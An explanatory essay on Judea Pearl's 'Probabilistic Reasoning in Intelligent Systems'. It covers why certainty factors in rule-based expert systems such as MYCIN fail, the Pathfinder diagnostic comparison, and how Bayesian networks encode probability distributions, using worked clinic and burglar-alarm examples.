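# Pearl's Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems: Bayesian networks and decisions under uncertainty

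## What Pearl's book set out to do

*Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988), by Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, is about how a machine should reason when it does not know enough to be certain. Pearl argues that the machine should represent its beliefs as probabilities and revise them by the rules of probability theory. To make the computation practical, he uses Bayesian networks, graphs whose nodes are variables (such as a disease, a symptom or a test result) and whose arrows point to each variable from the ones that directly influence it.

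People often have to make diagnoses and decisions with incomplete evidence. A physician may have to infer an infection from a fever, and a geologist may have to infer an ore deposit from rock samples. In the 1970s and 1980s, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers built "expert systems" for such jobs, programs meant to match a human specialist in one narrow field. They interviewed the specialist, wrote down the specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, and had the program apply the rules that fitted the evidence. For example, MYCIN helped physicians diagnose bacterial infections, and PROSPECTOR helped geologists find mineral deposits. Since most such rules have exceptions, MYCIN's designers gave each one a "certainty factor", a number between -1 and 1 for how strongly the evidence counts for or against the conclusion.

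Diagnostic programs were using explicit probabilities in the 1960s and early 1970s, before rule-based systems became popular, according to *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems*, a 1991 survey by Henrion, Breese and Horvitz. One program, by de Dombal and colleagues, diagnosed acute abdominal pain correctly over 90 percent of the time, while expert physicians averaged 65 to 80 percent. Enthusiasm still faded. The programs were awkward to use and fitted badly into a doctor's working day. They also assumed that each patient had exactly one disease and that symptoms were independent given the disease, a scheme that critics nicknamed "Idiot's Bayes". Rules then seemed a natural way to write down what experts know. The developers of MYCIN and PROSPECTOR thought of the numbers in their systems as rough substitutes for probabilities, which they believed they could not obtain.

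### Pearl's path to the book

Pearl wrote his doctoral thesis on superconducting computer memories and worked on memory devices in industry until semiconductors made that work obsolete. He then moved to UCLA, in 1970 according to his biographical sketch, or in 1969 according to *Engines of Evidence* (Pearl, 2016). Pearl recalls in *Engines of Evidence* that he then took up decision analysis, which breaks a hard choice into probabilities and preferences and then combines them to reach a decision. He got to automating such decisions ten years later. The only other group he knew of with that aim was Ron Howard's, which was in management, not computer science.

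By then AI researchers were building expert systems, and Pearl thought they were on the wrong track. He says the builders "modeled the experts instead of modeling the disease". The rules did not combine properly, so adding new ones meant undoing old ones, and once a system had a hundred rules nobody could keep track of how they interacted or prove anything about how the system would behave. Pearl wanted to model the disease or machine itself, so that if a car maker changed the fuel pump, whoever maintained the diagnostic program would only have to change the part that describes the pump.

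In *Bayesian Networks*, an encyclopedia entry he drafted in 1997, Pearl traces some of the inspiration for the networks to attempts in the late 1970s to model how readers combine what they expect a text to mean with the marks they see on the page. A reader has to work from meaning to letters and from letters to meaning at the same time. Diagnosis also works in both directions, because a disease predicts symptoms and symptoms are evidence of diseases. In 1982, Pearl published a method for coordinating the two directions in tree-shaped networks.

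Other researchers also argued for using probability in AI. Peter Cheeseman went further than most in *In Defense of Probability* (1985), where he declared AI's many rival schemes for handling uncertainty unnecessary. Charniak (1991), in *Bayesian Networks without Tears*, calls Pearl's book the best summary of the method but adds that many people contributed to the ideas. Supporters of probability were still a minority. Eric Horvitz, who attended the first conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 1985, told Communications of the ACM that people there who shared Pearl's outlook were considered outside the mainstream.

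### What the book contains

In the preface to *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, Pearl says his goal is to interpret probability with computation in mind. He wants to show that probability theory agrees with human intuition, suits networks and parallel computing, and can provide a single view of AI's other approaches to uncertainty.

Pearl divides the book into ten chapters and marks most sections with one to three asterisks to show their level, from basic issues to advanced research. Chapter 1 compares rule-based and probabilistic ways of handling uncertainty, and chapter 2 covers Bayesian inference and its puzzles. Chapter 3 defines the networks. Chapter 4, the longest, explains how to update beliefs in them when evidence arrives, and chapter 5 explains how to find the best overall explanation of the evidence, with faulty circuits and medical cases as examples. Chapter 6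 covers decisions in about forty of the book's more than five hundred pages. Chapter 7 collects extensions, including continuous quantities and uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, and chapter 8 covers how to recover a network's structure from data. The last two chapters discuss rival approaches, with chapter 9 on formalisms such as the Dempster-Shafer theory and chapter 10 on the logics that AI researchers had devised for drawing conclusions by default.

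The book omits one large topic, the shift from a probabilistic to a causal interpretation of the networks, which Pearl and others developed after the first edition. In the *Preface to the Fourth Printing*, Pearl regrets that he could not include it.

### The probability a reader needs

A small example with invented numbers introduces the concepts the book relies on. Each patient at a clinic has a certain infection or does not, has a fever or does not, and tests positive or negative on a quick test. Infection, fever and test result are each a *random variable*, a quantity with a list of possible values, exactly one of which is true, whether or not anyone knows which. One patient in ten has the infection. Of the infected, 80 percent have a fever and 90 percent test positive. Of the others, 20 percent have a fever from some other cause and 10 percent test positive by mistake.

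A *joint distribution* assigns a probability to every combination of values. Three yes-or-no variables have eight combinations:

| Infection | Fever | Test | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | positive | 0.072 |
| yes | yes | negative | 0.008 |
| yes | no | positive | 0.018 |
| yes | no | negative | 0.002 |
| no | yes | positive | 0.018 |
| no | yes | negative | 0.162 |
| no | no | positive | 0.072 |
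| no | no | negative | 0.648 |

The top entry is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9, and the others are calculated the same way. The entries add up to 1. You can answer any question about the three variables by adding up rows of this table. For example, the chance that a patient has a fever is the sum of the four fever rows, 0.26.

A *conditional probability*, written P(A | B), is the probability of A given that B is true. You get it by dividing the probability that both hold by the probability of B. Infection and fever occur together with probability 0.08, so among feverish patients the infected make up 0.08 / 0.26, or about 31 percent. *Bayes' rule* reaches the same figure from the numbers a doctor is more likely to have at hand:

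P(infection | fever) = P(fever | infection) × P(infection) / P(fever) = 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31

The rule uses how often a disease produces a symptom to calculate how strongly the symptom points to the disease. Belief in the infection starts at 10 percent (the *prior* probability) and rises to 31 percent once the fever is observed. If the test also comes back positive, only two rows of the table remain possible, and belief rises to 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.018), or 80 percent.

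The prior matters a great deal. If only one patient in a thousand had the infection, the doctor's belief after the same fever and the same positive test would be about 3.5 percent. Henrion and colleagues give the real example of mononucleosis and Hodgkin's disease, which can look alike in a lymph node biopsy although the first is fairly common and the second is rare. MYCIN had no priors, so in effect it treated all infections as equally common.

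Everything else in the book depends on *conditional independence*. Across the whole clinic, 18 percent of patients test positive, but 35 percent of those with a fever do. Among infected patients, the chance of a positive test is 90 percent with or without a fever. Among uninfected patients, it is 10 percent either way. Fever helps predict the test result only because it helps predict infection. Fever and test result are conditionally independent given infection, which means that once you know whether a patient is infected, learning one does not change the probability of the other. This is why multiplying three numbers was enough to fill in each row of the table, and why five numbers were enough for all eight rows.

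The doctor still has to decide whether to treat. Suppose an untreated infection keeps a patient in bed for ten days and a treated one for four, while the drug's side effects keep an uninfected patient in bed for one. The *expected value* of an uncertain quantity is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. A patient with a fever and no test result yet has a 0.31 probability of infection, so the expected time in bed is 0.31 × 4 + 0.69 × 1, or about 1.9 days, with treatment and 0.31 × 10, or about 3.1 days, without it. The doctor should therefore treat, even though the patient probably does not have the infection. A program that chose the most likely diagnosis and acted on it would wrongly withhold treatment. Pearl's chapter on decisions uses the same averaging, with utility (a number for how much the decision maker values an outcome) in place of days in bed.

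### The table that grows too fast

A table with eight rows is manageable, but each additional yes-or-no variable doubles its size, so n variables need 2^n entries. Thirty variables need more than a billion entries, and a hundred need about 10^30. Darwiche notes in *Modeling and Reasoning with Bayesian Networks* that a medical application may well require hundreds of variables.

Pearl (1986), in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, shows that computing with the full table is as impractical as storing it. To find the probability of a single variable, a program has to add up the entries for every combination of values of the other n - 1 variables, which makes 2^(n-1) terms. A conditional probability needs two such sums and a division. Someone would also have to supply all the numbers in the table.

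Early diagnostic programs kept the number of probabilities manageable by using Idiot's Bayes, which assumes that each patient has exactly one disease and that symptoms are independent given the disease. With ten diseases and twenty symptoms, these assumptions reduce the full distribution to 209 numbers. If patients can have any combination of diseases, and symptoms can depend on each other in any way, it takes 2^30 - 1 numbers, more than a billion. Pearl needed a representation between these extremes, in which an expert could state the dependencies that matter without having to specify numbers for the ones that don't.

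### The case against probability, and Pearl's reply

Many AI researchers objected to using probability to represent knowledge. Early work in the field followed a proposal by John McCarthy, one of its founders, to write knowledge down as statements in logic and let a program deduce the consequences. In 1969 advocates of this approach accepted that a theory of common sense would eventually have to deal with the probabilities of events, but they rejected putting a probability on every statement. They argued that people seldom have the information to come up with such numbers, and that it is unclear what number to put on a claim about *all* things of some kind. By the 1980s, according to Darwiche, critics had added that people do not seem to think in numbers and that experts disliked committing themselves to them. They also asked whether a conclusion would survive changing a 0.90 to a 0.95 and,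 if it would, why such precision was needed. Above all, they assumed that a probabilistic program had to store a table with the probability of every combination of its variables' values.

In ordinary logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when you add more, so a program that has deduced that a bird flies cannot withdraw that conclusion on learning that the bird's wing is broken. Researchers were inventing special logics to get around this. Pearl could instead argue for probability, which avoids the problem because new evidence can lower a belief as easily as raise it.

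Pearl answers the complaint about the size of the probability table by looking at how people judge likelihood. A doctor will hesitate to say how likely a patient is to have a fever, a cough, a negative test and two particular diseases all at once, but can quickly say how likely one disease is to produce one complication. Most people can also say with confidence whether one thing has any bearing on another, or whether it still would once they knew some third thing, even if they would refuse to give a number. Pearl concludes that human knowledge consists of conditional probabilities involving only a few variables, which rest on judgments of relevance, rather than entries in a giant table. Textbooks reverse this order by defining independence in terms of numerical probabilities.

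An expert can easily draw judgments of relevance as a graph, with arrows to each variable from the few variables that directly influence it. The expert then gives the probabilities of each variable for each combination of values of its direct influences. Multiplying these small tables together gives the entire joint distribution.

Pearl offers the observation as something any reader will recognise and reports no experiment, and one part of it looks shaky. In 1986 he held that people judge simple conditional probabilities reliably. But in the 2016 interview he describes a puzzle from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, which asks whether a blue-eyed mother is more likely to have a blue-eyed daughter or a blue-eyed daughter to have a blue-eyed mother. Most people pick the first, though the two probabilities are equal as long as blue eyes are equally common in both generations.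 Pearl takes this as a sign that people think in causes and not in probabilities. The puzzle weakens the claim about numbers more than the claim about relevance, since nobody in it doubts that the mother's and daughter's eye colours are connected.

Pearl's answer to the complaint about missing numbers was weaker. His best point is that the arrows keep their meaning however carelessly the expert estimates the probabilities. If the graph makes the test result irrelevant to the fever once you know about the infection, no bad estimate can change that. But bad estimates can still ruin the diagnosis, as happens when the clinic's prior drops from one in ten to one in a thousand. Darwiche judges that Pearl left the question of where the numbers come from largely unanswered, and that critics stopped objecting because the approach had so much else to offer.

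## Why certainty numbers on rules fail

Pearl opens his first chapter with rules such as "smoke suggests fire", which have too many exceptions to list. A number on each rule, like MYCIN's certainty factor, can summarise the exceptions, but problems arise when the program has to combine the numbers.

In what Pearl calls an *extensional* system, certainty is a property of statements, like truth in logic but with more degrees. The program calculates the certainty of "A and B" from the certainties of A and B by a fixed formula, whatever A and B are about. MYCIN, his standard example, takes the smaller of the two numbers. In an *intensional* system, the numbers belong to states of the world, like the eight rows of the clinic's table, and the program finds the probability of "A and B" by adding up the probabilities of the states in which both hold. At the clinic, 26 percent of patients have a fever,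 18 percent test positive, and 9 percent have a fever and test positive. Taking the smaller number would give 18 percent for both, and multiplying would give about 5. No fixed formula can find the right answer from 26 and 18 alone, because that answer depends on how fever and test results are connected.

PROSPECTOR used probabilities but combined them rule by rule, so Pearl classes it with MYCIN as an extensional system. He calls extensional systems "computationally convenient but semantically sloppy", and admits that intensional systems are clear in meaning but clumsy to compute with.

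### What rules get right

If-then rules are very convenient for a program. Given the rule "if two lines are parallel, they do not intersect", it can conclude that two lines do not intersect as soon as it establishes that they are parallel. Heckerman's *The Certainty-Factor Model*, a survey of MYCIN's method, describes two principles that make this possible and credits Pearl with separating them. *Detachment* means that the program can draw the conclusion regardless of how it established the "if" part of the rule. *Locality* means that it can do so regardless of what other information it has.

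Extensional systems apply both principles to uncertain rules. The program can take in evidence one item at a time, update the conclusions directly linked to it, store the results, and continue without revisiting earlier steps. In principle, a specialist can write a new rule without reading the hundreds already there.

A conditional probability doesn't allow that freedom. P(fire | smoke) = 0.8 sets your belief in a fire only if you know nothing else relevant besides the smoke. If you also know that someone is barbecuing, the 0.8 no longer applies, so a program has to check that nothing else it knows is relevant before using the number. Dechter (2011), in *Probabilistic Reasoning; Network-based reasoning*, a set of lecture slides on Pearl's chapter, calls an extensional rule a "procedural license" and an intensional one a constraint on the world. The first lets the program act on the rule alone,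 while the second only limits which probabilities are possible.

### The burglar alarm

The best-known test of this permission is a story that goes back to a 1983 paper by Kim and Pearl. In Heckerman's version, Mr. Holmes gets a call at work from his neighbour Dr. Watson, who says he can hear Holmes's burglar alarm. Watson is a practical joker, so Holmes rings Mrs. Gibbons, who drinks a little but is much more reliable, and she hears it too. A MYCIN-style program might have these rules:

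- If Watson calls, then the alarm sounded (0.5).
- If Gibbons reports it, then the alarm sounded (0.9).
- If the alarm sounded, then there was a burglary (0.99).

The numbers are certainty factors, and each measures a change in belief. A factor of 0.5 means that Watson's call moves belief in the alarm halfway from its previous level to certainty, not that the alarm is 50 percent likely.

When two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors x and y, MYCIN combines them as x + y − xy. Watson's call has a factor of 0.5 and Gibbons's report has 0.9, so the combined factor is 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.95. Gibbons's report adds 90 percent of the difference between Watson's factor and 1. When both factors are negative the formula is x + y + xy, and when the signs differ it is (x + y) / (1 − min(|x|, |y|)). The program multiplies factors along a chain of rules, so the factor for a burglary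 is 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94.

This is reasonable, and the rules improve on Idiot's Bayes in one way, by placing the alarm between the burglary and the calls. The neighbours respond to the alarm, not to the burglar, so even if Holmes knew that a burglary had taken place, Watson's call would make him expect a similar report from Gibbons. Idiot's Bayes would treat the two reports as independent given a burglary.

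Then Holmes remembers that earthquakes can set off the alarm. He turns on the radio and hears a report of one. The program needs two more rules: if the radio reports an earthquake, there was an earthquake (0.9998), and if there was an earthquake, the alarm sounded (0.95). The newscast therefore supports the alarm with a factor of about 0.95, which combines with the support from the calls to give 0.997. Belief in the alarm has risen, as it should. But the program then multiplies by 0.99 as before, and the factor for a burglary rises from 0.94 to almost 0.99.

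Holmes would conclude the opposite, because the earthquake accounts for the alarm and gives him less reason to suspect a burglar. When one cause of an observed effect is confirmed, belief in another cause falls. Pearl calls this *explaining away*, and it follows from Bayes' rule without any special provision. The rules do even worse if nobody has phoned. The newscast alone then gives a burglary a factor of 0.9998 × 0.95 × 0.99, or 0.94, so news of an earthquake supports burglary as strongly as two neighbours hearing the alarm.

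### Detachment and locality

Dechter's slides use a garden example to show how detachment and locality each fail. Wet grass is evidence of rain, and a sprinkler makes grass wet. If you know only that the sprinkler was on, a program that relies on detachment concludes that the grass is probably wet, and then that it probably rained. The second conclusion is absurd because the belief that the grass is wet came from the sprinkler. If you see that the grass is wet and also learn that the sprinkler was on, a program that relies on locality still applies the rule from wet grass to rain at full strength, even though the sprinkler already explains the wet grass.

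Pearl traces the failure to the direction of inference. *Diagnostic* reasoning goes from an effect to its cause, and *predictive* reasoning goes from a cause to its effect. Belief from a diagnostic step can safely feed another diagnostic step, as when the neighbours' calls raise belief in the alarm, which raises belief in a burglary. Belief from a predictive step should not feed a diagnostic one. An extensional system stores one number for the alarm, 0.997, and doesn't record how much of it came from the neighbours' calls and how much from an earthquake.

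A similar error occurs when pieces of evidence share a source, even if there are no competing causes. In an example that Heckerman takes from Henrion, radio, television and a newspaper each report that thousands of people have died after the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station. Suppose that each report carries a factor of 0.7. MYCIN's formula combines them into 0.973, which is reasonable if three reporters made their own enquiries. If all three relied on the same telephone interview, the second and third reports add little and the factor should stay near 0.7, but the formula still gives 0.973. It overcounts evidence from positively correlated sources and undercounts evidence from negatively correlated ones.

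### Why a patch does not help

The obvious way to repair Holmes's program is to add the rule "if there was an earthquake, then there was a burglary" with a negative factor. Heckerman tries −0.7, but in the arithmetic above even that is too weak. After the calls and the newscast, the factor for a burglary is 0.96, still higher than before the newscast.

A stronger number would lower belief in a burglary, but Heckerman's objection applies to a number of any size. If nobody has phoned, the newscast should not change that belief, yet the patch lowers it anyway. A factor of about −0.94 would make this drop cancel the false rise through the alarm, but that figure is the product of the factors on the two rules it has to undo. If Holmes buys an alarm that ignores earthquakes and someone deletes the rule from earthquake to alarm, the patch will still lower belief in a burglary after every earthquake.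 Whoever maintains the program therefore has to remember which rules depend on which, and modularity was supposed to make that unnecessary.

An accurate version needs a separate rule for every combination of observations. Heckerman and Horvitz's *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty* lists the rules for one phone call and a radio announcement, with these certainty numbers for a burglary: 0.8 for a call and no announcement, 0.1 for a call and an announcement, −0.01 for no call and an announcement, and −0.05 for neither. Four rules are manageable, but if the announcement is garbled and Holmes has to infer the earthquake from many small clues, the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of clues, and the list becomes too big to store, as the table was.

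### What a certainty factor turns out to be

MYCIN's designers defined certainty factors in terms of probability. If evidence supports a hypothesis, the factor is the rise in the hypothesis's probability as a fraction of the distance from its prior probability to 1. If evidence counts against the hypothesis, the factor is the fall in probability as a fraction of the prior. The designers could not derive their formulas for combining factors from this definition, and presented the formulas as approximations.

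Heckerman's *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (2013), an online reissue of a 1986 paper, shows that the same evidence can lead to different conclusions depending on the order in which the doctor hears it. In its example, a hypothesis has a prior of 0.4, and two pieces of evidence have certainty factors of 0.7 and −0.5. If the favourable evidence comes first, belief rises to 0.82 and then falls to 0.41. If the unfavourable evidence comes first, belief falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76.

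Heckerman therefore worked backwards. He kept the properties that the designers wanted, such as the order of evidence not mattering and each rule keeping its strength whatever else is known, and looked for probabilistic quantities that have them. He proved that every such quantity is a function of the *likelihood ratio*, written λ. It is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For MYCIN's own formula the match is exact:

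CF = (λ − 1) / λ when λ is at least 1, and CF = λ − 1 when it is less.

Watson's 0.5 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2 and Gibbons's 0.9 to a ratio of 10. Under Bayes' rule, independent likelihood ratios multiply, which gives 20, and this converts back to a factor of 0.95. The formula also works in the clinic example. Fever has a ratio of 4 and a positive test a ratio of 9, so together they multiply the odds of infection by 36. Prior odds of 1 to 9 become 4 to 1, or 80 percent, which matches the full table.

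Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent both given the hypothesis and given its negation. The clinic meets this condition, but most problems do not. Both independences can hold when there are only two possibilities, such as infected or not, but they almost never hold with three or more. Heckerman and Horvitz show why with three jars of jelly beans. Jar 1 holds one white bean and one black, jar 2 holds two white, and jar 3 holds two black. You are given a jar at random and draw beans from it without looking inside, putting each one back. If the first bean is black, jar 2 is ruled out and jar 1 is exactly as likely as before, so the rule "if black, then jar 1" needs a factor of 0. If you draw a white bean and then a black one, the jar must be jar 1, so the same rule needs a factor of 1. The draws are independent once you know the jar. But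 "not jar 1" covers both a jar that always gives white and a jar that always gives black, so if that is all you know, one draw reveals the color of all the others.

Johnson, whom Heckerman cites, proved in general that with more than two competing hypotheses, such as infectious organisms, the assumptions are consistent only if no hypothesis is updated by more than one observation. MYCIN's designers wanted to avoid the unrealistic independence assumptions of Idiot's Bayes but ended up with stronger ones. Idiot's Bayes requires independence given each hypothesis, and MYCIN also requires it given each hypothesis's negation.

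Multiplying factors along a chain from earthquake to alarm to burglary also assumes that earthquakes and burglaries are independent once you know whether the alarm sounded. Explaining away violates that assumption. Another problem is that MYCIN did not update the conclusion of a chain when the middle step became less believable. Heckerman's example is a rule that extroverts tend to do social work (0.4). Learning that someone likes solo backpacking trips makes extroversion less likely (−0.5), but MYCIN's formula leaves belief in social work unchanged. A consistent version needs a second number on the rule, for people who are not extroverts. If that number is −0.4, belief in social work changes by −0.2.

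Even where the assumptions hold, MYCIN's rules have a practical problem because they must run from evidence to hypothesis, such as from symptom to disease. Kahneman and Tversky found that physicians prefer to judge how often a disease produces a symptom. Henrion points out that this frequency is also more stable, since it does not change with how common the disease is.

### "It works anyway"

Despite these theoretical objections, certainty factors were probably the most widely used way of handling uncertainty in applied expert systems in the 1980s, according to *The Rational and Computational Scope of Probabilistic Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Schocken, 2013), a paper from that decade. Their defenders made the strong argument that the programs gave good answers. MYCIN performed as well as specialists in its field. Cooper and Clancey altered the certainty factors in its rules and found that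 this hardly affected its performance.

Schocken accepted the mathematical criticism and gave his own proof that certainty factors agree with their original definition only when the evidence is independent given the hypothesis, which he thought very unlikely in any problem that needs an expert. To explain the good results, he suggested that experienced builders sense this limitation and work around it by adding intermediate hypotheses, such as the alarm between the calls and the burglary, until the evidence around each one is roughly independent. If he is right, much of the credit belongs to the people who wrote the rules. The insensitivity that Cooper and Clancey found is also a weak defence, because if the numbers can change a good deal without changing the advice, MYCIN's success is little evidence that it combined them properly.

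### The Pathfinder comparison

Researchers could test the reply directly with Pathfinder, a program that Heckerman and colleagues built at Stanford to help pathologists diagnose diseases from lymph node biopsies. It covered 51 diseases and more than 130 features, most of them visible under a microscope. Its first version combined evidence by a method loosely based on the Dempster-Shafer theory, a rival to probability that can leave part of one's belief uncommitted. The team later switched to Bayes' rule without telling Bharat Nathwani, the pathologist who had supplied the program's knowledge. After a few cases, he asked what they had done to the program and called it fantastic.

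At the early workshops on uncertainty in AI, some researchers maintained that the choice of method made no real difference in large systems. Heckerman (2013), in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, first published in 1988, tested that claim by giving three methods the same probabilities from the same expert:

- *Simple Bayes* is Idiot's Bayes under a politer name.
- *Odds-likelihood* multiplies likelihood ratios separately for each disease and then rescales the results to add up to 1. It stands in for MYCIN, whose formula does the same thing in different units.
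- *Naive Dempster-Shafer* is the program's original method. Heckerman says its designers, himself included, knew little about uncertain reasoning at the time.

Heckerman drew 26 cases at random from those other pathologists had sent to the expert, with no diagnosis appearing twice. A trainee pathologist looked at the slides and recorded the features. The expert saw only this list, so he had the same information as the program, and gave his probabilities for the diseases. He then saw the three methods' answers in random order, rated each from 0 to 10 for how well it matched his beliefs, and gave his probabilities again. Heckerman dropped two cases in which the feature lists confused the expert and two of the methods ruled out every disease.

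Ratings don't measure whether an error would hurt a patient, so Heckerman measured that harm too. Mistaking a viral infection for cat-scratch disease means a few weeks of needless antibiotics. Mistaking Hodgkin's disease for a viral infection can cut the chance of a cure from 90 percent to under 20 percent. For pairs of true disease and diagnosis, the expert said what risk of immediate, painless death he would accept to be healthy again. He gave the risk in *micromorts*, or chances in a million, and priced minor harms in dollars, at $10 per micromort. This took about 20 hours. The loss in the table is the average extra harm from following a method's most likely diagnosis instead of the best diagnosis under the expert's final probabilities.

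| Method | Expert's rating (0 to 10) | Agreed with the best diagnosis | Average loss (micromorts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 8.52 | 17 of 24 | 831 |
| Odds-likelihood | 7.33 | 17 of 24 | 831 |
| Naive Dempster-Shafer | 0.03 | 12 of 24 | 10,587 |

The choice of method can matter. Using naive Dempster-Shafer instead of simple Bayes was as bad for the patient as an extra 1-in-100 risk of death, and a difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (significance level 0.004).

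The comparison between simple Bayes and the MYCIN-like method is much closer. The expert preferred simple Bayes, but only at a significance level of 0.07, and the patients would have fared the same with either. This result gives the defenders of certainty factors some support. Heckerman suspected that lymph nodes were an easy test, because the trainee had recorded every salient feature and, in 20 of the 24 cases, diseases with the same treatment and outlook accounted for 95 percent of the probability.

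He also found a reason to expect worse results elsewhere. If three equally likely diseases produce a certain kind of finding with probabilities 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, then as such findings accumulate, simple Bayes gives the 0.8 disease a probability approaching 1. The odds-likelihood method compares each disease with the average of the other two, so every such finding raises the odds of both the 0.8 and the 0.6 disease. Both probabilities approach 1, and after rescaling each disease ends up with half.

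The near-zero score of naive Dempster-Shafer may count against MYCIN more than the method's name suggests, because the method uses MYCIN's own formula for favourable evidence. The formula should take the change in belief that a finding causes, but naive Dempster-Shafer gives it the probability of the disease given that finding alone. According to Heckerman, MYCIN's experts had been asked for roughly this kind of number. If a disease has a prior of 10 percent, ten irrelevant findings would each contribute 0.1, and the formula would combine them into 0.65. Heckerman thought naive Dempster-Shafer had a more serious fault, which is that a finding that rules out a disease leaves its score unchanged. MYCIN at least had negative factors.

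The experiment covered only one field and 24 unusually hard cases, and the judge was the same man whose probabilities all three methods used. Heckerman warned against extending the results to other fields.

In 5 of the 24 cases, the expert preferred the answer from the MYCIN-like odds-likelihood method to the one from simple Bayes, apparently because some features were related in ways the program did not represent. Simple Bayes counted the same evidence twice and became overconfident, while the odds-likelihood method's tendency to blur differences partly made up for this. *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (Heckerman, 2019) reports that the expert then reassessed every probability for a new version, Pathfinder III, taking special care over unlikely events. Pathfinder IV later replaced simple Bayes with a network that could represent the dependencies between features.

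## How a Bayesian network represents a probability distribution

The arrows in a Bayesian network never form a cycle. Each variable has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values of its *parents*, the variables with arrows pointing directly to it. The probability that all the variables take a particular combination of values is the product of the matching entries, one from each table.

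### From the chain rule to the product formula

The method starts from the chain rule, which holds for any probabilities whatever. Put the variables in some order, X1 to Xn. The probability that they take the values x1 to xn is

P(x1, …, xn) = P(x1) × P(x2 | x1) × P(x3 | x1, x2) × … × P(xn | x1, …, xn−1)

This saves nothing by itself, because the last factor needs a number for every combination of all the earlier variables. The saving comes from independence. For each variable, look for the smallest set of earlier variables that *screens it off* from the rest. That means that once you know the values in the set, the other earlier variables tell you nothing more about it. Make that set its parents and draw an arrow from each. You can now drop everything except the parents from each factor, which leaves the product formula:

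P(x1, …, xn) = P(x1 | parents of X1) × P(x2 | parents of X2) × … × P(xn | parents of Xn)

In the example of Mr. Holmes's alarm, the variables are ordered as burglary, earthquake, alarm, radio report, Watson's call and Gibbons's call. Burglaries and earthquakes are independent, so the first two variables have no parents. The alarm depends on both of them, the radio report depends only on the earthquake, and each neighbour's call depends only on the alarm. The network's probability tables need 1 + 1 + 4 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 12 numbers, while a full table for six yes-or-no variables needs 63. For thirty yes-or-no variables with at most three parents each, the network needs no more than 240 numbers, while a full table needs more than a billion.

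A missing arrow rules out any direct influence between two variables, whereas an arrow only allows for one, and its table may turn out to show none. Pearl, Geiger and Verma (1989) state in *Conditional Independence and Its Representations* that, given its parents, each variable is independent of everything except its *descendants*, the variables you can reach from it by following arrows. They also show that the original order doesn't matter once the graph is finished, because any order that agrees with the arrows leads to the same graph.

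In 1986 Pearl wrote that the smallest screening set is always unique, but the 1989 paper limits this to distributions in which every combination of values has a probability above zero. Otherwise the set may not be unique. For example, if two earlier variables are the same temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit, either can serve as a parent, and you have to pick one.

### Why local judgments always fit together

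If you ask an expert for probabilities piece by piece, the answers can easily contradict each other. Suppose an expert says that, of three fair coins, the first always matches the second, the second always matches the third, and the first never matches the third. Each statement is possible alone, but no joint distribution satisfies all three. Asking about only two of the pairs avoids the contradiction but can leave many distributions possible, so some questions have no definite answer.

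Pearl shows that the tables of a Bayesian network avoid both problems. When we sum the product formula over the values of the last variable, that variable has no children, so it appears only in its own table, whose entries add up to 1 for each combination of its parents' values. The sum therefore removes that table and leaves the product for the remaining variables. Repeating this for each remaining variable, from last to first, gives a total of 1, as a probability distribution requires. The same cancellation shows that calculating P(alarm | burglary, earthquake) from the joint distribution gives exactly the number the expert wrote down.

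The expert can therefore fill in the alarm's table without considering the radio. Any set of answers is consistent as long as each row adds up to 1, though the answers can still be wrong.

### Why the order matters

The construction works for any order of the variables, but some orders produce far more arrows than others. Pearl's example is a row of independent coins and a detector that goes off if any of them lands heads. If the coins come first, the only arrows run from each coin to the detector. If the detector comes first, every node ends up connected to every other.

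To see why, take three fair coins and suppose you know the detector went off. The first coin is then heads with probability 4/7. The second is heads with probability 1/2 if the first was heads, but 2/3 if it was tails. If the first two were tails, the third must be heads. Each coin therefore needs the detector and all the earlier coins as parents.

Similarly, if Holmes's network starts with the alarm, the earthquake needs both the alarm and the burglary as parents. An expert would then have to say how likely an earthquake is given that the alarm sounded and nobody broke in, which few people could do offhand. With the numbers below, the probability is 86 percent.

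Yet people tend to agree about which things influence each other directly. Pearl attributes this to their habit of ordering events by cause and effect, which usually gives the sparse graph. He speculates that people could not communicate without this shared convention. The mathematics so far does not depend on whether the arrows really mean causes.

### The alarm in numbers

Suppose that on a given night the probability of a burglary is 0.01 and the probability of an earthquake is 0.02. The alarm sounds with probability 0.95 if there is only a burglary, 0.30 if there is only an earthquake, 0.965 if there are both and 0.001 if there is neither. The product formula gives the probability of each way the alarm could come to sound:

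| Burglary | Earthquake | Probability of this pair | Alarm, given the pair | Pair and alarm together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.0002 | 0.965 | 0.000193 |
| yes | no | 0.0098 | 0.95 | 0.009310 |
| no | yes | 0.0198 | 0.30 | 0.005940 |
| no | no | 0.9702 | 0.001 | 0.000970 |

The last column adds up to 0.016413, the probability that the alarm sounds. The two burglary rows make up 0.009503 of that, so when Holmes learns that the alarm sounded, his belief in a burglary should rise from 1 percent to 0.009503 / 0.016413, or 57.9 percent. His belief in an earthquake should also rise, from 2 to 37 percent.

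Then he hears that there was an earthquake. Only the first and third rows remain possible, and belief in a burglary falls to 0.000193 / 0.006133, or 3.1 percent. This is *explaining away*, which MYCIN's rules got backwards. The same four numbers produce both the earlier rise in belief and this fall.

Holmes's belief in a burglary does not fall all the way back to 1 percent, because an earthquake sets off the alarm only 30 percent of the time, so the alarm is still slight evidence of a burglary. If Holmes had instead learned that there was no earthquake, his belief would have risen to 91 percent.

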